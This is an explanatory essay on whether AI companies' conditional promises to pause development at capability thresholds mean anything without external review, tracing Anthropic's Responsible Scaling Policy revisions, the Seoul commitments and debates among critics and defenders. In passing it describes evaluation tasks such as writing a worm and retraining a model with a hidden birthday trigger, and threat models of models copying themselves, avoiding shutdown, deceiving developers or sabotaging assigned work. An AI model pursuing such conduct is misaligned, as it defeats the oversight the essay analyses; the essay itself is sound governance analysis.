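# Are promises to pause AI development at capability thresholds meaningful without external review?

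## What is a conditional pause commitment, and what counts as external review?

A conditional pause commitment is a promise by an AI company to stop developing or releasing its models if they show a specified dangerous ability before specified protections are in place. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised more broadly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. A capability threshold is the level of ability that should trigger the pause. A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes its thresholds, safeguards and decision rules, such as Anthropic's RSP or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

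The difficulty with these promises is that the company that judges whether it has to stop is usually also the one that would lose money and fall behind competitors by stopping.

### Where the idea came from

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted an unconditional pause, one that would begin immediately regardless of test results for any particular model.

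A conditional design followed in September 2023, when ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The group became an independent nonprofit called METR that December. Under its design, a developer would say in advance which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, test its models as they grew, and pause if they gained dangerous abilities before it had adequate protections. METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only if the danger appeared. It noted that the design would work only if the evaluations were accurate enough.

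A week earlier, on 19 September 2023, version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP had taken effect. In it, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals and committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. The label "conditional pause commitment" came slightly later. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz offered it as one of several names he would accept in place of "responsible scaling policy", during a dispute over whether such promises were worth having.

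Outside scrutiny was part of the design of RSPs from the start. METR listed accountability among the five components of a good policy, by which it meant that key stakeholders could verify whether a developer was keeping its commitments, third parties had opportunities to criticise, and nobody could change the policy hastily or secretly. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks. It revised its passage on this in October 2023 because readers feared that it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

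The promise became an industry norm, at least on paper, at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, includes a pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge to halt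 but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

### Seven pieces of the promise

A flat ban on training beyond a certain size has few terms to define, but the promise about the novice and the biological weapon has seven: what capability triggers the pause, who measures it, who decides that the model has reached it, what must then stop, what ends the pause, who may amend the promise, and what happens if the company breaks it. A company can word the promise strongly and still leave most of these terms undefined.

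A pause trigger such as "can help a novice" doesn't specify how much help, or compared with what. In 2023, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. That risk can't be measured directly, so a company also needs a proxy test, which has to come back positive early enough to leave time to act. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) between a positive test and the level it feared. It promised to test again after every fourfold increase, so that a model could not cross the whole margin between two tests.

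Who runs the test matters because a model's abilities show only when testers work to draw them out, so a careless test makes the model look safer than it is. In October 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and it may have been right, but only the people who had run the tests could check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models itself, argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, and that this also applies to choosing which risks to test for.

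After a positive test, the company still has to decide what to do. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, the company would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Some such step is unavoidable, since METR also wanted to avoid evaluations that constantly raise false alarms. But a company with a launch date can use this step to talk itself out of an unwelcome result, so it matters a good deal who decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next.

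The fourth piece is which activities must stop. The opening example covers only release. The company could keep using the model internally and train a stronger one, while the dangerous model sat on servers from which someone might steal it. METR's worked example, also about biological weapons, sets separate conditions for halting deployment and halting development. If a developer cannot prevent users from extracting weapons help, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, it must secure them as best it can and build no further models with that ability until its security is good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's later survey of company frameworks, also lists halting deployment and halting development as separate elements.

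In the example, the pause lasts "until these safeguards work", so the commitment needs a standard for judging whether they work. Under the demanding standard Anthropic set in 2023, world-class experts would spend many dozens of hours per topic attacking the safeguards, which would pass only if the experts failed to get seriously useful help towards a catastrophe. When it announced the policy, the company stressed that this differed from a commitment only to run such attacks, which it could meet whatever the result. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. For the most extreme abilities, such as automating AI research itself, METR considered a pause with no end date, because developing the science needed for adequate protection might take a long and unpredictable time.

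All of this applies only until the policy is changed. Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees outside the company's management, but it does not need the trust's consent. The 2023 policy also let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe, after talking to governments. Anthropic would then make its case in public as far as possible. METR had recommended a similar clause, on condition that a developer invoking it tell its employees, its board and the state authorities plainly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic withdrew the unilateral pledge to pause in February 2026 through a general rewrite of the policy, without relying on the emergency clause.

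The remaining question is who deals with a breach. Anthropic's 2023 arrangements consisted of quarterly reports on any deficiencies from the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board and the Trust, and an anonymous complaints channel that staff would get in time. The Seoul signatories likewise promised to keep their commitments through internal accountability. A very small case shows how this works in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the extra days had made for better tests, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months. The explanation is reasonable and Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but the same company broke the rule, found the breach, assessed it and rewrote the rule.

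### Five degrees of outside involvement

Outsiders could take part in any of the seven pieces. The Seoul text requires signatories only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. Beyond that minimum, there are five degrees of outside involvement.

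The lightest form of external review is private consultation, in which a company asks outside experts for their views and keeps the answers private. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will "usually" do this with drafts of its Risk Reports, which periodically set out the risks of its models and its reasons for proceeding.

Procedural review goes a step further by having an outside party check whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

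In a published review of substance, outsiders examine the company's evidence and reasoning and publish their own judgment. For a pause commitment, only this kind of involvement counts as external review. That excludes consultants, who may see the reasoning but cannot publish, and procedural reviewers, who may publish but do not assess whether the company's conclusions were right.

With required approval, a company cannot go ahead with a decision until a named outside person or body agrees. Anthropic's policy includes a partial example. If the company justifies going ahead largely on marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the Risk Report. The example is partial because the board is the company's own and the trustees, though outside management, hold their powers within the company's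 governance.

The strongest degree of external review is legal power, where a public authority can forbid a release whether or not the company consents. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate. Its 2023 announcement had compared the RSP to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. The comparison fits the testing, but those manufacturers also answer to regulators. An airliner needs a certificate from a government regulator before it carries passengers, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles but can be ordered by a regulator to recall them.

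"External review" can mean anything from a serious examination to a formality. A review is concrete when the company has fixed five things beforehand: a named reviewer, a trigger for the review, guaranteed access to the evidence, the reviewer's right to publish, and a date before the decision. If the reviewer isn't named, the company can choose one after seeing its own results. Without a fixed trigger, it can find that no review is due. A reviewer without access to the evidence can judge only a summary, and one without the right to publish can only advise the company. A review that reports after the release is too late to affect the decision.

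By this measure, the review terms in Anthropic's 2026 policy are stronger in some respects than in others. Every section of a Risk Report must go to at least one reviewer, with cuts only for legal reasons, and reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. These terms give reviewers access to the report but not to the model. Reviewers must meet criteria such as having no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice, but there is no standing reviewer. Review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research (roughly, that AI could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress) and the public report is significantly redacted, or if the Trust asks for a review. The research institute GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reviewer receives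 the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and has 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive may already have approved it. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and hopes to move the review earlier.

### Transparency and constraint

Outside involvement can provide transparency or constraint. Transparency means others can learn what the company knows, decides and does. Constraint means someone or something can stop the company from proceeding or penalize it for doing so. The two are easy to confuse because a published warning can seem to restrain the company even when it only informs people.

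Suppose a company has made the promise about the novice and the biological weapon, and its tests show that its new model gives novices real help. The company has built a filter to block dangerous answers, but its own testers got past it twice in fifty hours of trying. The chief executive considers that good enough and wants to release the model.

Under private consultation, two virologists see the results in confidence and object that two failures in fifty hours is far too many. They can only try to persuade the chief executive, who hears them out, disagrees and releases the model. The public never learns that they objected.

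A procedural reviewer arrives some months later, finds that the tests ran on schedule and the right officer signed the form, and passes the company. Outsiders now have accurate information about the company's paperwork, but many of them will take it as a finding that the filter works. The review also constrains the company a little, since a company expecting it is less likely to skip a test, but it doesn't constrain the judgment that two failures were acceptable.

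In a published review of substance, an outside specialist reads the test records and reports publicly whether the safeguards meet the promise. This makes the process almost fully transparent, but the company can still release the model on the same day that the specialist finds the safeguards inadequate. The finding constrains the company only if other people act on it, such as customers who leave, employees who refuse to cooperate, or legislators who respond.

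Required approval, by contrast, constrains the developer but provides little transparency. If the specialist refuses, the developer can't proceed with the model, but the public may not be told. The strength of this constraint depends on the sixth piece of the promise. If the board can delete the approval rule without the specialist's agreement, a refusal holds only until the board decides to do so.

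A public authority with legal power to stop the release does not have that weakness, because the company cannot amend the law. The authority can also penalise a company that disobeys. But it can act only on the information it receives. If the company's testers had given up after ten hours and recorded no failures, an authority that relied on their report and had no access to the model would have concluded that the filter worked.

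## Why might a company keep a promise that only it can judge?

Early defenders of these promises expected companies to begin by judging themselves. They thought a promise could still help, because it would force the company to build safeguards in time, give employees a standard to appeal to, make a breach embarrassing and give legislators a text to copy. Critics doubted all of this in 2023, and both sides have gained some evidence since.

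### Promising before it hurts

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that people who wanted AI development to stop at once presumably had some condition in mind for ending the pause, so they should press companies to write that condition into their policies. He thought companies and governments would accept this more readily than an immediate pause, because they would be giving up only something they might have later rather than something they already had.

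Hubinger's plan began with companies adopting such policies. At first they would only have to show that a model was too weak to do serious harm, which he thought testers could do reliably. Governments would then base binding rules on the policies. He hoped that by the time models were strong enough to threaten human control, researchers would understand their inner workings well enough to tell whether they were safe. A company that couldn't show its model was safe would have to stop until it could. Hubinger recognized that companies might test their own models too leniently, and suggested that they commit to using an external auditor.

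Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, argued for it again in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which presents conditional promises as a compromise between people who disagree about the danger. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company, so he is hardly a neutral source. But like METR, he thought voluntary commitments would not be enough, and he expected the scheme's success to depend on qualified external auditors and regulation.

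The ease of promising early is also a reason to doubt the promise, because a company that gives up nothing today has not shown what it will do when the condition is met. In the comments under Hubinger's post, Adam Scholl quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". The company decides what is necessary, and its view may change as it gets closer to meeting the condition. A defender can still see the policy as good design, since a rule that stops only dangerous work is better than one that stops everything.

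*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a later post by a critic, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A promise written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. The post argues that companies should now pause because models have done these things, or nearly done them. No company had actually made that promise. But the example suggests that a trigger that seems alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time models reach it, and that an early promise is useful only if its wording still holds when the trigger no longer seems alarming.

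### How a promise forces work

Karnofsky mainly hoped that a promise would act as a forcing function, a constraint that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Suppose a company announces that it will not launch a model with some dangerous ability until a particular safeguard works. It forecasts when its models will have that ability, which sets a deadline for the safeguard, and it hires and budgets to meet that deadline. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. If all developers worked under such promises, they would have to compete partly on the quality of their safeguards, which defenders called a race to the top.

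This mechanism can work even if the promise can be broken. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that it relied only on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly tied to safety. He added that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

### What Anthropic built in 2025

The defenders' best evidence is the stricter set of protections that Anthropic switched on when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company grades its protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until then, all its models had run under ASL-2, for which Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. The new ASL-3 protections are supposed to hold against sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic's *Activating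 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that a model in the near future might.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards that use classifiers, which are AI systems trained to recognise a certain kind of content. The classifiers check what users send and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material as it appears. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past the safeguards consistently enough to extract long chains of instructions. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and when they find one, it can generate similar attacks and train a new classifier on them.

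Anthropic combined more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a thief who had broken in would still need a long time to copy them over a slow connection, which would give the security team a better chance of noticing. These safeguards had drawbacks, as the classifiers required what Anthropic called moderate extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions.

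Karnofsky, who advised on the policy from inside the company, believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like it. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Much of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low, and update them whenever those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with complaints, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure that partners who offered the models on other platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared company goal, only some of them would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak because so many parts had to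 go right.

His account is more believable because it includes problems. Some employees thought the ASL-3 security standard required preventing even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. He worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller security work across the company, and he is unsure whether even the jailbreak protections were worth the effort.

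The case supports the claim that a promise can make a company do expensive safety work before any test proves it necessary. The evidence that the promise caused the work is weaker, because it is the judgment of someone who worked on the policy, and there is no similar company without a policy for comparison. Fear of lawsuits or public scandal might have produced some of the same safeguards.

The case is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would have paused. Its protections were ready when the model was, and Anthropic later described their cost to the company as reasonable, so it did not have to choose between keeping its promise and launching the model. Anthropic also had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It applied the protections because it could not rule this out, and reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that the model was below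 the threshold.

### When the target is out of reach

Karnofsky saw the forcing effect fade when Anthropic turned to the next level. People understood ASL-4 and the level above it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He describes a choice between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

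The promise put the company under pressure when it measured its models' abilities. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop on its own, which Karnofsky thought could be extremely damaging to it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. GovAI also reports that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that its models had reached the higher thresholds.

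Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best with a target that is ambitious but achievable. His conclusion also suggests a problem with letting companies judge themselves. A company under pressure can respond to a difficult standard by building safeguards, but if the standard is nearly impossible to meet, the easiest response is to find that it does not apply yet. A stricter promise can therefore make the company a less reliable judge of its own models, which makes an outside check on the measurements more valuable.

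### Employees, reputation and the text of the law

Cautious employees can cite a written policy, which carries more weight than their own opinion. In 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, according to Karnofsky, when people have proposed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers work, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update of the report. He likes this arrangement because it discourages risky changes without forbidding them. The arrangement relied on the company publishing the report and didn't require an outside reviewer.

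Employees can use such a standard only while the leadership accepts it. Karnofsky grants that these policies get most of their effect from people inside the company who take them seriously. He expects that a company that adopted one merely to look good would drop it once it became burdensome. One critic, commenting on the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy truly bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. The employees may well have meant it, but they did not control the policy's text. Another participant replied that the case for the policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

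Concern for its reputation deters a company from breaking a promise only if someone would notice the breach and others would care. For example, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of its approach, by the time it reached ASL-3. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, its policy described ASL-4 abilities in general terms but did not contain the detailed warning tests. Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that it had a rigorous process for making changes. Its main list of revisions did not highlight the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

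Lovely credited Anthropic with keeping most of its commitments, and pointed out that the only penalty for breaking them was possible damage to its reputation. That damage seems to have been modest, since Anthropic answered the criticism and Claude Opus 4 stayed on the market. Lovely's article is evidence that an attentive outsider can catch a change in a public document, but a bad decision about private test results would be much harder to catch.

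Some people never expected the wording to bind the company. A discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked readers after Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand. Even if he had, "empty" is too strong, because the policy helped to produce the ASL-3 protections. The word fits the pause clause better, since no one had yet seen that clause stop a model.

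Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish documents of this kind. Karnofsky had argued in 2024 that voluntary policies would show which practices were workable, and that formal standards, audits and regulation could follow over the next few years. The publication requirements support that argument, but he said in 2026 that lawmakers had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. He had found them much more willing to require practices that companies already follow than ones that no company has adopted.

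That preference limits what copying can achieve, because a pause that no company has carried out is not an existing practice. Commenters on the version of *RSPs are pauses done right* posted to the forum LessWrong had also warned Hubinger that a policy might look adequate to governments while being inadequate. They thought this would be more harmful than an obviously weak policy, because it would remove the pressure for anything better. Hubinger shared the worry but thought good advocacy could prevent that outcome. At the start of 2025, another commenter judged that Hubinger's title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about policies enforced through international regulation.

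### Those who wanted to stop immediately

Some critics objected to making a pause conditional at all. When Hubinger complained that a pause was too vague a demand, Greg Colbourn replied that companies should stop building bigger AIs and work out later whether and how to restart. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who defended the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause objected to the conditional version's assumptions that companies could keep scaling safely until a test came back positive and that the models would then still be safe for a substantial period. The commenter would not rule out a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each tenfold increase in computing power, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives in a population of eight billion.

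The figure depends entirely on the 1 per cent, which reflected a distrust of anyone's intuition and was not based on measurement. Hubinger thought the next generation of models was very unlikely to pose a substantial risk. Other supporters of conditional pauses added that a later pause would give researchers stronger models to study and would probably have more public support, since evidence of danger would have accumulated. The dispute is therefore about how likely the tests are to detect danger in time. People who trust the tests lose little by waiting, but without that trust there is no reason to accept a promise that depends on them.

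Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, raised an objection that applies even if the tests work. A company that makes a conditional promise assumes that the pause will end once it has the right safeguards, but developers might discover that nobody knows how to make the next generation safe. In that case, he wrote, the same competitive pressure that had discouraged the company from pausing would push it to lift the pause as quickly as possible. He wanted developers to show outside organisations that further scaling was safe before they went ahead, and he did not assume that they would ever succeed.

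Hubinger's position partly allows for this. He thought the most likely route to a full stop was a policy with conditions for restarting that are essentially impossible to meet. He was less convincing on who would decide that the conditions had been met. If a company refuses to start a required pause, outsiders might recognise that it has broken its promise. If it pauses and then declares its safeguards good enough a month later, it appears to have kept the promise, and only someone who can examine the safeguards can tell whether it did. A company's own judgment is therefore probably a weaker check at the end of a pause than at the beginning.

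### When is keeping the promise worth the cost?

A simple model helps to show how these arguments fit together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company keeps its promise if

pL + v > C

Here p is the chance that others notice a breach, and L is what the company loses if they do, through fines, lost customers or departing staff. The company's attachment to the promise, v, is what its leaders would give up to keep their word even if nobody were watching. C is the cost of pausing. L, v and C are in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

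Let L be 400, v be 30 and C be 100. If the company judges itself in private and has only a 10 per cent chance of being caught (p = 0.1), then pL is 40. Adding v gives 70, which is less than 100, so the company breaks its promise. If p rises to 0.3, the total becomes 120 + 30 = 150 and the company keeps it. The company's character and the cost of the pause are the same in both cases. The switch comes at p = 0.175, where 400p + 30 equals 100.

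| Situation | p | L | v | C | pL + v | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company judges itself | 0.1 | 400 | 30 | 100 | 70 | No |
| Outside review makes a breach easier to notice | 0.3 | 400 | 30 | 100 | 150 | Yes |
| Law adds a penalty | 0.1 | 800 | 30 | 100 | 110 | Yes |
| Rivals pause too | 0.1 | 400 | 30 | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| Thorough review, but few people react | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 75 | No |
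| Pausing becomes very expensive | 1.0 | 400 | 30 | 500 | 430 | No |

Review and law each help in the table, but each depends on the other because the model multiplies p by L. A reviewer who would expose nearly every breach makes little difference if exposure costs the company only 50, and neither does a heavy fine if no one can discover the breach. At p = 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed 7,000 before the company kept its promise.

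C depends partly on what rivals do. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, and it loses less if they stop too. The claim that no company can sustain a pause alone holds in the model only when C is larger than everything on the other side, as in the last row, where the company breaks its promise even if exposure is certain. Critics who expect competition to intensify as AI becomes more powerful are in effect predicting that C will rise faster than L.

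The ASL-3 protections fit the model as a case where keeping the promise cost little. If building the safeguards on time had cost 50 in these units, the company would have built them even at p = 0.1, since 70 is more than 50. The same company, with the same values, could then break its promise when a pause cost 100. Its good conduct in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how it would act later, when keeping a promise costs more.

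The defenders' arguments mostly concern L and v. Embarrassment raises L. Employees who believe in the policy raise v, and may also raise p a little because they could report a breach. But a company can also amend its promise openly instead of keeping or breaking it, and this may harm the company less than a breach would.

A larger omission is that the model treats every failure as a choice. Suppose v were 1,000, so that the company would never knowingly break its word. It tests a new AI model, finds no dangerous ability and releases it, but its testers had failed to give the AI the tools it needed to do the dangerous task. A higher L or v could have prevented this honest mistake only by making the testers more careful.

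David Krueger, an AI researcher, pressed Hubinger on this point in 2023. He argued that new ways of drawing abilities out of models appear often and unpredictably, and that a model connected to other software may be able to do far more than it can alone. Hubinger conceded that his claim about reliable testing was probably too strong. He thought a company could manage the problem by keeping its strongest models in-house, or by giving them only to a few partners whose tools it could test directly.

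A reviewer may be able to correct such a mistake. In the discussion of Karnofsky's 2026 post, a member of METR's staff wrote that one purpose of independent technical review is to find problems that companies have missed. A company that wants to keep its promise has good reason to welcome this. The reviewer needs enough access to repeat or extend the tests, but no power to punish the company.

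## Can a capability threshold be fixed in advance?

A reviewer who repeats a company's tests still has to know which result should make the company pause development. Anthropic has found this hard to specify. Five of the eight revisions it had made to its policy by July 2026 rewrote the threshold for AI systems that can act or do research on their own. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these changes, usually with a reason.

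### Five tasks and a pass mark

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) made early signs of autonomous replication one of two triggers for ASL-3 protections. A model fully capable of replication could gather money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down. Anthropic planned to test for simpler steps towards this, and gave five sample tasks that would each take a human specialist about two to eight hours. One was to write a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) and get it onto poorly defended computers. Another was to retrain a small open model to insult anyone who asked when its birthday was, and otherwise behave normally.

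The model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once, because Anthropic expected developers could easily improve on a 10 per cent success rate. The threshold was passing half the tasks, which meant three of the five. The scoring was nearly mechanical. In the birthday task, the retrained model had to give at least five insults in response to ten phrasings of the question, and answer at least eight of ten simple questions sensibly. At Anthropic's budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, an outsider with access to the model could have repeated the whole set for about $50,000.

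It was less clear what a pass would mean. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objected that the 50 per cent mark was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. IAPS preferred thresholds stated as risks, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Such thresholds are closer to what people care about, but no test can measure them directly. Anthropic's later drafts faced the same trade-off, becoming harder for a tester to score as they described the real danger more closely.

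Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had used different autonomy tasks in its latest evaluations before amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required the amendment first. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a stronger test, and it may well be right.

### From a test to an argument

Version 2.0, also from October 2024, turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations, but stricter protections would no longer follow automatically. Anthropic said it had adopted the original trigger while still working out which threats mattered, and no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3.

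Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for automated AI research. It feared that AI that sped up AI development could produce new dangers faster than the company could assess them. A model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute.

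Anthropic based its numerical threshold for dramatic acceleration on three estimates. Between 2018 and 2024, it estimated, the computing power used for leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. It put the yearly gain from better algorithms at a further factor of 2.8, and from improvements made after the main training at another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A thousandfold increase within one year would therefore cross the threshold. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had used 2 instead, the same calculation would have put the threshold at about 550.

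The same version replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case, a written argument that a model is far enough below a threshold. The argument had to cover how someone might cause harm with the model, the test results, how hard the testers had tried to draw out its abilities, and how much it might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

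In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic complained that employees would now design evaluations "on the fly" and that a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model would judge the results. Another participant replied that the old policy had not fully specified any evaluation either, and that the executives could only accept or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. The reply is right about biological weapons, for which the 2023 policy contained no finished tests, but it understates how much the policy specified for replication, where the five tasks came with prompts, budgets and scoring rules.

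A prespecified test prevents a company from choosing its evidence after seeing the results, but a model can pass and still be dangerous in ways the test does not measure. An affirmative case requires the company to explain why it believes the model is safe, including in areas the tests do not cover. But someone has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and at Anthropic that was the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

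### What "cannot rule out" does to a threshold

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. A model that reached it required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development, and it required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the model.

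Under these versions, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic followed this rule when it protected Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model was dangerous. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would carry on as before, but one that must act unless it can show the chance is below 5 per cent would have to switch on its protections. The second rule brings in protections much earlier, even though the written threshold is the same.

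The rule also discourages careless testing, because a company that has tested poorly cannot rule much out. But the policy gave no percentage for acceptable doubt, so Anthropic's executives decided how much to accept. And as models become too capable for the available tests, the company may be unable to rule out abilities that the models do not have. Anthropic had expected there might be a substantial period when it could not satisfy itself that its models were below a threshold, even though they were not demonstrably close to it.

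On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted, however, that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work it was given, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because ASL-3 security was already in place, publishing the report met much of what Anthropic would have had to do if it had declared the threshold crossed.

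### Two years of progress in one

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 from its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept a single research threshold, which a model crosses when Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. The company said it could not yet describe in much detail which evaluations it would use to make that determination.

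The word "determines" reversed the burden of proof. Before the rewrite, doubt about whether the research threshold had been crossed counted as a crossing. Afterward, unclear evidence left the threshold unmet, because Anthropic had to conclude that a crossing had happened.

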